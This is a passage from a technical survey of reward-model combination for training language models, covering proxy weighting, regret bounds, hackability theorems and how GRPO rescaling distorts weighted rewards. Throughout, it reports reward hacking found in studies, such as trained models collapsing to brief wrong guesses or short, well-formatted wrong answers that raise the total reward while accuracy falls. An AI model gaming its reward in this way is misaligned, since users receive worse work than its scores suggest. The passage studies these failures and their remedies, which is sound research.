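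Merging therefore seems to give about the same quality as a small ensemble with a quarter of the computation for scoring. It is less clear that merging reduces reward hacking more than averaging does. The experiment's gold scores came from a larger model that was trained on the same preference data and may share the experts' errors. Even so, the gold score of the policy trained with the six-expert version peaked and then declined. All the experts also start as identical copies and learn from the same data, so there is little reason to expect their errors to differ where that data is biased.

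Afrin and Shihab tested combinations of five reward models on 120 school maths problems with exact answers. A very small language model wrote 32 solutions to each problem, and the reward models' scores were used to choose among them. Selecting by the average of all five scores gave a correct solution for 10.0% of the problems, compared with 7.5% for the single reward model that had done best on separate data. The minimum and two more elaborate rules reached 10.8%, too small a difference to separate them from the average. About 37% of the problems had a correct solution among the 32, so every rule missed most of the possible improvement. The language model solved only 3% of problems per attempt, and a stronger one might give different results.

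### Thresholds in a composite reward

A developer who mixes proxies for different criteria also has to decide how far to push each one. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, studied composite rewards, which combine simpler reward models for different aspects of language quality. Raising each component's score helps only up to some threshold, and they found that correlation between the components significantly affects where these thresholds are. A developer therefore can't measure a safe level for each proxy separately and assume it still applies in the mixture.

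Moskovitz and colleagues keep each proxy within its useful range by treating the thresholds as constraints during training. Each proxy's weight changes as the policy approaches or passes that proxy's threshold. They report that this improved performance in evaluation. But the method could conflict with a user's stated weights if an important criterion has an inaccurate proxy.

Finding the thresholds requires some measure of the true reward. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes a method for one reward model, in which the experimenters trained several policies without a KL penalty, compared the learned scores with a gold model's, and chose the most cautious threshold. When several proxies are correlated, their thresholds have to be found together, so testing ten levels of each takes 100 combinations for two proxies and ten billion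 for ten. Moskovitz and colleagues avoid a full search by adjusting the thresholds during a single training run, but they still need a trustworthy evaluation to guide the adjustment.

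## Finding the user's weights, and acting when they are unknown

A user can get the wrong policy even if every proxy is accurate, because someone still has to find the weights. The lemma behind rewarded soups guarantees only that suitable coefficients exist. To find them, Rame and colleagues score many candidates with the user's reward on validation samples, which requires some access to the true reward.

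Finding the user's weights takes much less information from the user than learning a reward from scratch. A reward model usually takes thousands of comparisons to train, whereas a user of five proxies has to supply only four numbers, since the weights sum to one. But the number of candidate weightings grows quickly with the number of proxies. In steps of 0.1, there are 11 possible weightings of two proxies, 1,001 of five and 92,378 of ten. Scoring a network for each of that many weightings is feasible with an automatic metric but not with a person. If the user's reward is a weighted sum of the proxies, the user can supply the weights once, and the weighted proxies can then score the candidates.

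A developer also can't detect a failure that doesn't occur in the validation samples. If a policy invents a quotation in one answer out of 1,000, there is an 82% chance that 200 sampled answers contain no invented quotations, and the developer would then choose the weights as if the problem didn't exist.

### Weights depend on units

A user's choices show how many units of one score they would give up for a unit of another, so the weights change whenever the units do. Suppose a developer retrains the factuality model and its scores come out three times as large. The old weights of 0.5 for completeness and 0.5 for factuality then act like 0.25 and 0.75. To serve the same user, the developer has to change the weights to 0.75 for completeness and 0.25 for factuality.

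This makes it risky to ask people for their weights directly. "Factuality matters twice as much to me" has no definite meaning until someone defines a unit of factuality. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025) add in *LoRe* that preferences are often hard to put into words, so users may not know what weights they want.

When the proxies are also learned from data, the weights are even more ambiguous. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* points out that any invertible change to the set of proxies, with a matching change to the weights, leaves every prediction the same, so weights describe a user only in combination with a particular set of proxies. For example, a developer could replace R_1 and R_2 with their sum and their difference. A user with weights 0.8 and 0.2 would then have weights 0.5 and 0.3, because 0.5(R_1 + R_2) + 0.3(R_1 − R_2) = 0.8R_1 + 0.2R_2.

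### What wrong weights cost

Suppose the user's weights are w_1, ..., w_N and the developer trains on estimates ŵ_1, ..., ŵ_N. Let π_b be the best policy for the user, π the best policy for the estimated weights, and d_i = J_i(π_b) − J_i(π) the difference between them on proxy i. Then

regret = w_1d_1 + ... + w_Nd_N

Since π is the best policy for the estimated weights, we also know that

ŵ_1d_1 + ... + ŵ_Nd_N ≤ 0

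Subtracting a number that is zero or negative can't make the regret smaller, so

regret ≤ (w_1 − ŵ_1)d_1 + ... + (w_N − ŵ_N)d_N ≤ B · (|w_1 − ŵ_1| + ... + |w_N − ŵ_N|)

where B is the most by which any proxy's average can differ between two policies.

In the summariser example, the averages range from 3 to 9, so B = 6. For a user at 0.8 / 0.2 and a policy trained at 0.5 / 0.5, the weight errors add up to 0.6 and the bound is 3.6. The actual regret was only 0.8, because policy B was available and suits a wide range of users. If A and C were the only policies, they would tie at equal weights, and training might pick C. For this user, C is worth 4.2 and A is worth 7.8, so the regret would be exactly 3.6. The bound therefore can't be improved in general.

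A KL penalty makes small errors much cheaper. The shortfall on the penalised objective is β times the divergence between the policy obtained and the ideal one, as before. A standard inequality for bounded variables (Hoeffding's lemma) then gives

shortfall ≤ (B′ · total weight error)² / 8β

where B′ is the most by which any proxy's score can differ between two outputs. With B′ = 2, β = 0.5 and a total weight error of 0.2, the shortfall is at most 0.04. Halving the error reduces that to 0.01. Moderately accurate weights may therefore be good enough when the penalty is strong, but as β falls towards zero this bound becomes useless and only the linear one remains.

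Both bounds assume that the user's reward is a weighted sum of the proxies and that training finds the best policy for the weights it is given. They cover only the loss from wrong weights. A missing criterion or a proxy that badly overrates some outputs can cause a much larger loss.

### Conflict is always possible, but it can be small

A theorem in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) seems to contradict this result. They call two rewards hackable if the rewards rank some two policies in opposite orders. They prove that if the available policies include every small variation on some policy, two rewards can avoid such a conflict only if they rank all policies identically or one of them rates all policies the same. The set of all stochastic policies meets this condition, and so does the set of policies within any fixed distance of the best proxy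 score, so ignoring badly trained policies doesn't help.

Suppose a proxy mixture weights completeness and factuality at 0.5 each, while the user weights them at 0.51 and 0.49. A change that lowers completeness by 0.97 and raises factuality by 1 then raises the mixture by 0.015 but lowers the user's reward by 0.0047. If the two sets of weights differ at all, some changes raise the mixture and lower the user's reward, and a continuous range of policies always includes such a change.

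But the user's loss in this example is tiny. The derivation above works for any two policies, not only the best ones. If the mixture rates π at least as high as π′, then switching from π′ to π costs the user at most B times the total weight error. This limits the size of the conflicts that the theorem shows exist. Skalse and colleagues call their definition arguably too strict and suggest counting a conflict only if the true values differ by more than some ε. For errors in the weights, ε can be set to B times the total weight error.

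When the number of policies is finite, a proxy with the wrong weights may never rank two policies in the opposite order from the true reward. Skalse and colleagues describe a robot that can clean any combination of three rooms. The proxy gives one point per room, while the owner values the attic at 1, the bedroom at 1.5 and the kitchen at 2. With these values, the proxy never scores a cleaning plan above one the owner values more. If the kitchen is worth 3 to the owner, the proxy scores cleaning the attic and bedroom above cleaning only the kitchen, even though the owner values the first plan at 2.5 and the second at 3.

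They also prove that for a finite set of policies, every reward has some different, non-trivial reward that never conflicts with it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a condition in this theorem. The policies' behaviour, measured by how often each takes each action in each situation, must not all lie on one straight line; having two policies that behave differently isn't enough. On a line, any two non-constant rewards that don't conflict must rank the policies identically.

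Skalse and colleagues conclude that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable and recommend validating any policy trained on one before deploying it. They stress that a hackable reward won't necessarily be hacked.

### Learning weights from choices

If the proxies are fixed, a developer can estimate a user's weights with logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes. For two answers y₁ and y₂, the model is

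P(user prefers y₁) = σ(v_1(R_1(y₁) − R_1(y₂)) + ... + v_N(R_N(y₁) − R_N(y₂)))

The fitted numbers v_i needn't sum to one. Their total reflects how consistently the user chooses, and if they are all non-negative, dividing each by the total gives the weights. The fitting problem is convex, so every local optimum is a global one.

How much we learn about a user's weights depends on which options we ask them to compare. If one summary is both more complete and more factual, we learn almost nothing from the user's choice about how they trade completeness against factuality. But if one summary scores 2 points higher for completeness and the other scores 1 point higher for factuality, a user who picks the more complete one probably gives completeness a weight above one third.

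*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* automates this by asking the user, at each step, to compare the two answers for which their choice is most uncertain given their earlier choices. In its tests, 15 questions chosen this way worked as well as more than 40 chosen at random. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) applies a similar idea to robots, asking about the features that a person's earlier teaching left unclear.

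A small trial also tested the factorisation method with 28 volunteers. Each made 15 comparisons, which set their weights, and then chose between ordinary GPT-4o answers and versions adapted to them. They preferred the adapted answers 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%). This is encouraging, especially since the proxies came from simulated users. But if most volunteers liked the same changes, a single adjustment for everyone could have done nearly as well. Showing volunteers answers adapted to somebody else would test whether the individual weights mattered.

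Bose and colleagues learn the proxies and the weights together. Their method, LoRe, fits a small set of reward functions to the choices of many users, with separate weights for each user. For a new user, it fits only the weights. The table compares LoRe's accuracy in predicting new users' choices with that of a single reward model for everybody.

| New users | Comparisons per user | LoRe | One reward model |
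|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, very diverse | 9 | 93.3% | 86.4% |
| Chatbot users (PRISM) | About 4 | 71.0% | 61.0% |
| Annotators of Reddit summaries | 50 | 66.7% | 64.3% |

The simulated users' rewards were weighted sums of ten reward models, so the assumption that a user's true reward is a weighted mixture of the proxies held by construction. With real people, accuracy was much lower and the benefit ranged from 2 to 10 percentage points. Inconsistent choices, missing criteria and non-linear preferences could all contribute to the difference.

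These percentages also don't measure how accurate the weights are. If most pairs contain one answer that nearly everyone prefers, poor weights can still predict most choices. Training may then produce answers for which the weights matter a great deal.

### Proxies that have lost the differences between people

Fitting weights can't help if the proxies don't capture the ways users' preferences differ. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) gives the example of one user who prefers formal answers and another who prefers casual ones. A reward model trained on both users' choices gives the two styles almost equal scores. Changing that model's weight can't recover either user's preference, because its score hardly depends on style.

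*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* provides evidence that the choice of features matters when fitting weights to a new user. The experiments used simulated users who liked or disliked each of 13 features of an answer, such as its length or number of adverbs. A method that learned its own features from data recording who made each choice predicted about 70% of new users' choices after ten comparisons. The experiments also tested an ordinary reward model trained without that information. Fitting only its last layer to each new user did no better than using the same model for everyone.

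So a developer who wants to offer users a choice of weights should record which annotator made each comparison. The error bound in the same work implies that extra comparisons from the same people eventually stop helping, while adding people keeps reducing the error. For a fixed number of comparisons, the bound is lowest when each one comes from a newly sampled person, but recruiting that many people may cost more than it saves.

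### Calibrating on a small set of checked answers

When a task's answers can be checked exactly, a developer can tune the weights more directly. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, tuned them to maximise the true reward on 200 checked questions. In their main test, one language model wrote up to 200 solutions to each school maths problem, and the scores they combined were the likelihoods that four models gave to those solutions. They evaluated the tuned combination on 1,119 other problems.

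| Model writing the solutions | One sample | Equal weights | Calibrated weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 43.7% | 55.5% | 62.8% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 44.1% | 56.0% | 66.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 63.6% | 71.6% | 76.9% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.5% | 84.3% | 84.3% |

Calibration helped most when a weak model wrote the solutions, because the method could then rely on the stronger Phi model's scores. It made no difference when Phi wrote them. All four models score the same thing, so the test is more about how much to trust each judge than about how a person weighs one criterion against another.

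Some of the calibrated weights were negative. In a separate test on multiple-choice questions about images, Wang and colleagues used an artificial proxy whose accuracy they could set. When its accuracy fell below about 40%, roughly the rate of random guessing, its best weight became negative, because a proxy that is reliably wrong helps rule out answers. Requiring non-negative weights would discard this information.

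They also tried a formula that sets the weights from the average scores and the correlations between them. When Gemma generated the solutions, the formula gave 43.4%, slightly worse than a single sample. They attribute this to nearly redundant scores, which make the calculation unstable. Near-copies caused the same instability in the agency model.

### A floor when nobody knows the weights

A developer may have to train a system before learning anything about its users. Even then, there is one guarantee for every user whose reward is a weighted sum with non-negative weights. A weighted average is never lower than the smallest number in it, so

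J*(π) = w_1J_1(π) + ... + w_NJ_N(π) ≥ min over i of J_i(π)

The policy with the highest minimum therefore has the best guaranteed value. Among the summarisers, B guarantees every user at least 7, while A and C guarantee only 3.

As before, though, the minimum depends on the proxies' scales. If the completeness model scored out of 100 instead of 10, the rule would pick C, the most factual and least complete of the three.

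A developer can remove part of this dependence by minimising the largest possible regret instead. The value of the best policy is a convex function of the weights, so a policy's regret is highest for a user who cares about only one proxy. Minimising the largest regret therefore gives the Tchebycheff rule described earlier, with equal weights. Adding a constant to a proxy no longer changes which policy is chosen, but multiplying the proxy by ten still can.

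Both rules can be very cautious. Suppose one policy scores 7 for both completeness and factuality, and another scores 9 for completeness and 6.9 for factuality. Maximising the minimum selects the first, giving up 2 points of completeness for 0.1 of factuality, although every user who gives completeness a weight above 5% would prefer the second. This caution also conflicts with adding more proxies, because each new one can lower a policy's minimum score but never raise it. With 50 proxies, the choice of policy may depend entirely on the criterion that is hardest to satisfy.

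A little information about the user helps. Suppose the developer learns from a few questions that the weight on completeness is between 0.7 and 0.9. Policy A is then worth at least 7.2, more than B's 7, so the developer can safely choose A. If the range were 0.6 to 0.9, A could be worth as little as 6.6, and B would still be the cautious choice.

### Averaging over a belief about the weights

A developer can assign probabilities to different weights and maximise the expected true reward instead of planning for the worst case. When the true reward is a weighted sum, its expected value equals the reward under the average weights. If a user is equally likely to have weights of 0.8 / 0.2 or 0.2 / 0.8, the developer should train at 0.5 / 0.5 and get B, which has a true reward of 7 in either case. Learning which weights the user has would raise the reward to 7.8, so asking is worthwhile if being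 asked lowers the user's reward by less than 0.8.

The difficulty is in forming the belief, especially when sources of evidence disagree. *Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) gives the example of Alice, who says she wants avocado toast but nearly always chooses cake. She may say so only to impress her friends, or she may want to eat better but give in to temptation. Her words and her choices imply different preferences, so at least one of the two inferences must be wrong, even if each assigns high probability to its answer.

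Multiplying likelihoods is the usual way to combine independent evidence, but it works badly when the sources conflict. Suppose one source puts a weight at 0.1 and the other at 0.9, each with a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.05. Multiplying gives an estimate of 0.5 with a standard deviation of only 0.035, which practically rules out both sources' estimates.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues argue that the system should become less certain when its sources conflict. They propose four criteria for the combined belief:

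- It should allow for either source being wrong about any single feature, so it should include every reward that takes some weights from one source and the rest from the other.
- It should include the trade-offs between those the two sources suggest.
- If both sources lead to the same behaviour, most of the rewards it considers likely should lead to that behaviour too.
- The behaviours that the two sources recommend should come up about equally often.

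They illustrate the need for intermediate trade-offs with four hypothetical flights, costing $1 for 9 hours, $2 for 5 hours, $6 for 2 hours and $9 for 1 hour. Alice asks for the shortest flight, but she has usually bought cheap ones. The reward inferred from her request treats an hour as nine times as bad as a dollar, which selects the 1-hour flight. The reward inferred from her past purchases does the reverse, which selects the 9-hour flight. If an hour is as bad as a dollar, the 5-hour flight is best, and if it is twice as bad, the 2-hour flight is best. An assistant that considered only the two original rewards would never offer the 5-hour or 2-hour flight.

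The criteria conflict. Trusting the two sources when they agree lets the system act without constantly asking questions, but doesn't protect it if both are wrong in the same way. Krasheninnikov and colleagues found that every method they tested in a toy environment traded caution against usefulness. They also want the system to keep its options open while it learns. It could start a task while uncertain about the reward, then stop to get more information before a step that can't be undone, such as buying a ticket.

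### Guarding against every correlated reward

All of these methods for unknown weights assume that the set includes the right criteria. A more general approach assumes only that the proxy and the true reward are correlated on ordinary behaviour. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) measures this correlation, r, over the situations and actions that a base policy produces. A mixture with slightly wrong weights usually meets this assumption. For example, if two proxies are uncorrelated and have equal variance, mixtures weighted 0.8 / 0.2 and 0.5 / 0.5 have a correlation of 0.86. A proxy that omits a criterion also meets the assumption, as long as it is still correlated with the true reward.

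Let a be the rise in the proxy reward over the base policy, measured in standard deviations of the proxy under that policy. Let χ² be the chi-squared divergence, which is the average, over the new policy's behaviour, of how many times likelier each action has become, minus one. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that the true reward rises by at least

(a − √((1 − r²)χ²)) / r

of its own standard deviations. With a = 0.9, χ² = 1 and r = 0.8, the guaranteed rise is 0.375. With r = 0.4, the formula gives −0.04, so the true reward might fall.

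Laidlaw and colleagues suggest replacing the KL penalty with one based on the chi-squared divergence, which grows much faster as the policy moves to behaviour that was rare before. For systems that act over many steps, they also measure the divergence over the situations the policy reaches, because small changes in its actions can add up to very different results. In the traffic simulation, optimising average speed without a penalty lowered the true reward from −2.3 to −57.4 (in thousands). With their penalty, the true reward instead rose to −1.15, close to the −0.93 from training on the true reward.

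For a language model, the base policy scored 16.4, and the trained policies scored 9.2 with no penalty, 16.8 with the KL penalty and 16.9 with the chi-squared penalty. The difference between the two penalties is small compared with the variation between training runs. A developer who switches from the KL penalty to the chi-squared penalty also can't use the exact formula for combining specialists, because the chi-squared divergence is not a barrier function.

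Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, directly maximise the true reward in the worst case over all rewards with a given correlation. They show that this worst case is

r·a − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − a²)

In the example with r = 0.8, this guarantees a rise of 0.46 instead of 0.375. The newer guarantee is larger, but it is positive in exactly the same cases as the older one, so it doesn't extend the range of safe policies. Every reward in the comparison has the same variance under the base policy, so the result doesn't depend on arbitrary units, as the simple minimum does.

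Protecting against all correlated rewards can be too cautious, since no person would have many of those rewards. Liu and colleagues therefore also consider a version limited to weighted sums of known features, with unknown weights. To get a simple solution, they transform the features to be uncorrelated and then require non-negative weights on the transformed features, which isn't quite the same as requiring them on the original features. This version had the best worst-case performance over weighted sums of the features used in training. Its performance declined when the test added features of the true reward that were missing from training.

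The developer also has to choose r without knowing the true reward. Laidlaw and colleagues chose their penalty's strength using the true reward, which Liu and colleagues note is impossible in practice. Liu and colleagues instead train with several values of r and keep the policy with the best worst-case result, but each result depends on the value of r used to calculate it. They acknowledge that there is no principled way to choose r.

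In the pandemic simulation, the proxy left out the political cost of restrictions. The base policy had a true reward of −12.3. Training on the proxy without a penalty lowered this to −29.6, while the best penalty that Laidlaw and colleagues tested raised it to −10.2. Training on the true reward reached −2.7, so most of the possible improvement required including the political cost.

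## How training on a sum of rewards goes wrong

Even with accurate proxies and the right weights, training can miss the best policy for the weighted sum. One reason is that popular training algorithms rescale the sum before using it. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common choice for language models, compares several answers to the same prompt, and its rescaling can cancel the weights.

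### How GRPO can erase the weights

GRPO samples a group of answers to each prompt and gives answer i a total reward r_i. It then computes an advantage for each answer:

A_i = (r_i − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Older algorithms train a second network to predict the expected reward, and GRPO avoids this by using the group's mean reward.

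Suppose the user's weights are 0.9 for correctness and 0.1 for brevity, and the model writes four answers to a problem.

| Answer | Total reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, long | 0.9 | 1.72 |
| Wrong, brief | 0.1 | −0.40 |
| Wrong, long | 0 | −0.66 |
| Wrong, long | 0 | −0.66 |

The weights work as intended here, and the brief wrong answer becomes less likely.

On a harder problem, all four answers might be wrong and one of them brief. The rewards are then 0.1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.025 and a standard deviation of 0.043, so the brief answer has an advantage of 1.73. Raising the weight on brevity from 0.1 to 0.5 would multiply both the mean and the standard deviation by five and leave the advantage unchanged. Training therefore reinforces the brief wrong answer as strongly as it reinforced the correct answer to the easier problem, however small the weight on brevity.

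Such groups can be common early in training. Before training, Qwen3-4B, which several experiments below use, solved about 5% of a set of hard maths problems per attempt. At that rate, about two thirds of groups of eight attempts contain no correct answer, and the share is higher if some problems are harder than others.

A variant called Dr. GRPO skips the division by the standard deviation. The brief wrong answer's advantage is then 0.075 at a weight of 0.1 and 0.375 at a weight of 0.5, so the advantage again depends on the weight.

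### When the easier reward takes over

Li and colleagues study the conflict between an easy reward and a hard one in a small model. If the rewards are for correctness and brevity, the policy can guess, try to solve the problem, or do something that earns neither reward. With probability η, guessing and trying to solve the problem both give a correct, brief answer. Otherwise, guessing gives a brief but wrong answer, and trying to solve the problem gives a long answer that is correct with probability ρ. The table shows the results for ρ = 0.9 and η = 0.1.

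| Action | Chance of being correct | Chance of being brief | Value at 0.5 / 0.5 | Value at 0.9 / 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.19 |
| Solve | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.505 | 0.83 |

Their theorem covers any scoring rule that treats the two rewards alike, scores an answer that earns one reward above an answer that earns neither, and never scores an answer lower for earning both. If ρ and η are below 1, a policy trained with GRPO ends up always guessing, even if it initially prefers solving. Guessing has the higher average advantage because it always earns at least one reward, whereas solving sometimes earns none. The proof follows the average update, ignoring sampling noise, and gives no estimate of how long the takeover lasts. In one calculated case, it took a million updates.

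Whether this harms the user depends on the true reward. If the true weights are w_P for correctness and w_A for brevity, with w_P larger, then

value of solving − value of guessing = (1 − η)(ρw_P − w_A)

Always guessing is therefore reward hacking exactly when ρw_P > w_A. For a user with weights 0.9 / 0.1 in the table, training on the equal sum gives a true reward of 0.19, compared with the 0.83 available. This loss of 0.64 is within the earlier bound for wrong weights, which is 0.8 here. The wrong weights cause the loss in this example, because solving is the best policy under the user's own weights.

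GRPO can also fail with the right weights. When ρ = 0.3 and η = 0, solving is worth 0.27 to the same user and guessing is worth 0.1. In Li and colleagues' calculations, a policy trained on the correct sum with ordinary policy gradients learns to solve from any starting point. With GRPO, it learns to guess if it starts out guessing 60% of the time and solving 10%, even when brevity has a thousandth of the weight of correctness. At that starting point, 78% of groups of eight contain no correct answer.

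### The brevity experiment

Li and colleagues then trained real models on maths problems, with one reward for a correct answer and another for using fewer than 200 tokens. Pass@4 is the share of problems for which at least one of four attempts is correct. The last two columns show each trained Qwen3-4B model's score on two weighted sums, calculated from the published rates of correct and brief answers.

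| Training reward | Pass@4 | Correct per attempt | Brief | Value at 0.5 / 0.5 | Value at 0.9 / 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness alone | 0.634 | 50.3% | 19.9% | 0.35 | 0.47 |
| Equal sum | 0.220 | 20.7% | 100% | 0.60 | 0.29 |
| 0.9 / 0.1 sum | 0.213 | 20.0% | 100% | 0.60 | 0.28 |
| Brevity counts only if correct | 0.581 | 43.8% | 70.5% | 0.57 | 0.46 |

Training on either sum produced models that gave an answer of about nine tokens with no working. Asked for the remainder when 46^925 is divided by 21, a smaller model trained on the equal sum answered 1, but the correct answer is 4.

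The model trained on the 0.9 / 0.1 sum scored 0.28 on that sum, while the model trained on correctness alone scored 0.47 on it. Training on the sum therefore failed to find a much better policy that was achievable for the chosen weights. This is evidence against the training method, not the weights. With the equal sum, training did what the developer asked, since the model trained on it had the highest score for equal weights.

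Standardising may not have caused the failure at 0.9 / 0.1. The model was correct only 5% of the time before training, so even bare guesses were a large improvement, and any algorithm might have settled on them. Running Dr. GRPO with the same weights would have helped to separate these explanations, but Li and colleagues ran it only with the equal sum, where it also collapsed. A KL penalty didn't help with the equal sum either, because the models still collapsed at β = 0.01 and learned almost nothing at β = 1.

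Some weighted sums and minimum rules did avoid collapse:

- In another test, a faulty checker rewarded any negative answer, although only about 5% of the problems had one. With weights of 0.9 / 0.1, Qwen3-4B kept a pass@4 of 0.616. The smaller Qwen3-1.7B fell to 0.040 with the same weights, and every weight on the faulty reward from 0.1 to 0.5 eventually led to nearly 100% negative answers.
- Training on the minimum of the two rewards left Qwen3-1.7B at 0.387 in that test, below the 0.481 from correctness alone but far from collapse. Qwen3-4B fell to 0.051 under the same rule.
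- In a brevity test with a limit of 128 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B stayed between 55% and 62% correct under both the equal sum and the minimum by fitting its reasoning into the limit. Training on correctness alone reached 77%.

The Llama models had solved about half of their training problems beforehand, so groups with no correct answer were probably much rarer. Weights that worked for one model may not be safe for another.

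### Three faults that look alike

When training on a sum gives a policy the user dislikes, there are three possible faults, and each needs a different repair.

- The weights are wrong, and other weights on the same proxies would describe the user.
- The weights are right, but the optimiser distorts them or gets stuck.
- The user's intention was never additive, so no weights on these proxies describe it.

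A developer can check the optimiser by scoring several trained policies on the sum used in training, as in the table above. If a policy trained some other way scores higher than the one trained on the sum, the optimiser has failed to maximise the sum. If the policy trained on the sum scores highest but the user dislikes it, the sum doesn't match the user's true reward.

Asking the user how much brevity is worth in a correct answer and in a wrong one helps separate the other two faults. A weighted sum gives brevity the same value in both, so it doesn't describe a user who values brevity only in correct answers.

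The condition ρw_P > w_A leads to the same conclusion. With weights of 0.9 / 0.1 and η = 0, a quick guess is the better choice under this reward on any problem that the model solves less than one time in nine. A user who would object to guesses on hard problems doesn't have this reward, even if the weights sound like a reasonable description of their priorities.

Of the failures in this section, only non-additive intentions contradict the premise that the true reward is a weighted sum of the chosen proxies. Training can use the wrong weights even if the right ones exist, because they are hard to find, and this matters a great deal in practice. An optimiser failure is a problem with the training method.

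### A rising total with falling accuracy

Yuan, Fan and colleagues, in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen3-4B on maths with three equally weighted rewards. These were for accuracy, for putting the reasoning and the answer in the required tags, and for length, with full marks up to 2,800 tokens and none at 3,000 or more. Between steps 35 and 40, the total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 out of 3, while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090. The model had shifted to giving short, correctly formatted but wrong answers, which earn two of the three points.

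Their remedy changes the weights during training. It raises the weight of any reward that lags behind the others, fluctuates or has stopped improving, and lowers the weight of rewards that are already high and steady. The table gives average scores out of 100 across three maths benchmarks.

| Training | Accuracy | Format | Length | Average of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.9 | 25.6 | 56.4 | 46.0 |
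| Fixed equal weights | 37.5 | 94.4 | 94.2 | 75.4 |
| Adaptive weights | 60.7 | 70.2 | 69.3 | 66.8 |

Adaptive weights gave much better accuracy, but fixed equal weights gave a higher average score, which is what training with them optimizes. A user whose true reward was that average would have lost almost 9 points by switching to adaptive weights. On these scores, the adaptive policy is better for users who give accuracy more than about 51% of the weight and split the rest equally. The fall in accuracy is therefore mainly evidence that equal weights were wrong for users who put most of the weight on accuracy.

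Changing the fixed weights to 0.5 for accuracy and 0.25 each for format and length raised accuracy to 45.9, with the other two scores at about 97. Yuan and colleagues don't report results for any fixed weighting that favoured accuracy more, so it isn't clear how much of the remaining gap can be closed only by changing the weights during training.

By default, the adaptive method uses no information about what the user values. In this test it raised the weight of accuracy, which most users would care about most, but it would have done the same for a minor style reward that lagged. The method also has less to correct when the rewards agree. With three strongly correlated rewards for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, Qwen3-4B averaged 78.9 with fixed weights and 79.5 with adaptive weights.

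### Standardising each reward separately

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) standardises each reward within the group before weighting and adding the rewards, rather than after. It then rescales the total over the whole batch of prompts to keep its size stable.

This preserves the weights in the group of four wrong answers. Correctness is the same for all four, so it contributes nothing. The brief answer gets 1.73 times the weight on brevity, or 0.17 at a weight of 0.1 and 0.87 at a weight of 0.5. The final rescaling divides by the same number for every prompt, so the brief answer still gets a smaller value at the lower weight.

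GDPO also distinguishes between some reward combinations that GRPO treats the same. In a group of two answers where one earns no reward, GRPO gives the other the same advantage whether it earns one of two equally weighted rewards or both. GDPO doubles that answer's advantage if it earns both.

But GDPO divides each reward by its standard deviation, so the weights apply to standard deviations instead of units of reward. Suppose 8 of 16 answers are correct and one is brief. The standard deviations are 0.5 and 0.24, so dividing by them roughly doubles the influence of brevity relative to correctness. The ratio of the standard deviations changes as the model learns and differs between prompts, so GDPO doesn't exactly optimise the user's weighted sum either, even if the developer enters the right weights.

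Yuan and colleagues tried GDPO with the same three equally weighted rewards. Accuracy was 52.5, compared with 37.5 under GRPO, while the average of the three scores was almost the same, at 74.9 compared with 75.4. A user who weighted the three rewards equally would barely notice the difference, but anyone who cared a little more about accuracy would prefer the GDPO policy. PPO, an older algorithm with a second network, had an accuracy of 54.3 but an average of only 54.5. These are mostly single training runs, so small differences mean little, but the accuracy gap of 15 points or more suggests that the choice of algorithm matters a lot even with the same weights.

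Liu and colleagues found that when models learned to call software tools, simply dropping the standard deviation left 0% of the resulting model's outputs in the correct format, compared with 76% under GRPO and 81% under GDPO. The correctness reward ran from −3 to 3 and the format reward from 0 to 1, so without rescaling, the correctness reward may have outweighed the format reward.

*MO-GRPO* (2025) also rescales each reward by its variance, so that all of them contribute evenly, and reports better results than GRPO on translation and instruction following. The method did much worse in Li and colleagues' brevity experiment, where Qwen3-4B had a pass@4 of 0.217, about the same as with the equal sum. Making two rewards contribute evenly doesn't help when one of them should matter far more. The theorem about guessing doesn't cover *MO-GRPO*. In the model with ρ = 0.9 and groups of eight, a policy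 that already favours solving can keep solving under this method if η is above about 0.18.

### Rewarding brevity only in correct answers

A developer can also make the easy reward depend on the hard one. Li and colleagues do this with the formula

R = R_P(1 + λR_A) / (1 + λ)

where R_P is 1 for a correct answer, R_A is 1 for a brief one, and both are otherwise 0. With λ = 1, a correct brief answer earns 1, a correct long answer earns 0.5, and every wrong answer earns 0. In the brevity experiment, this made answers 44% shorter than training on correctness alone did. They prove that in their small model GRPO then learns to solve, for any positive λ, as long as solving sometimes succeeds.

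This rule is still a weighted sum, but of different proxies:

R = [1/(1 + λ)] · R_P + [λ/(1 + λ)] · R_P R_A

The product R_P R_A is a proxy for being both correct and brief. Adding a combined feature like this can make it possible to write a non-additive reward as a sum. The result is therefore evidence against mixing correctness and brevity as separate proxies, but it supports the broader idea that a better set of proxies can reduce misspecification. The developer has to know which combination to add, and adding more separate style rewards would not provide it.

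The choice of λ seems to matter less than the choice of weights in an ordinary sum. Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy stayed between 25% and 28% as λ went from 0.25 to 4.

Liu and colleagues tested a similar rule on DeepSeek-R1-7B, with a limit of 4,000 tokens. The table gives results on AIME, a difficult maths competition.

| Training | Accuracy | Answers over the limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 85.6% |
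| GRPO, separate length reward | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO, separate length reward | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO, length counts only if correct | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, length counts only if correct | 57.7% | 12.3% |

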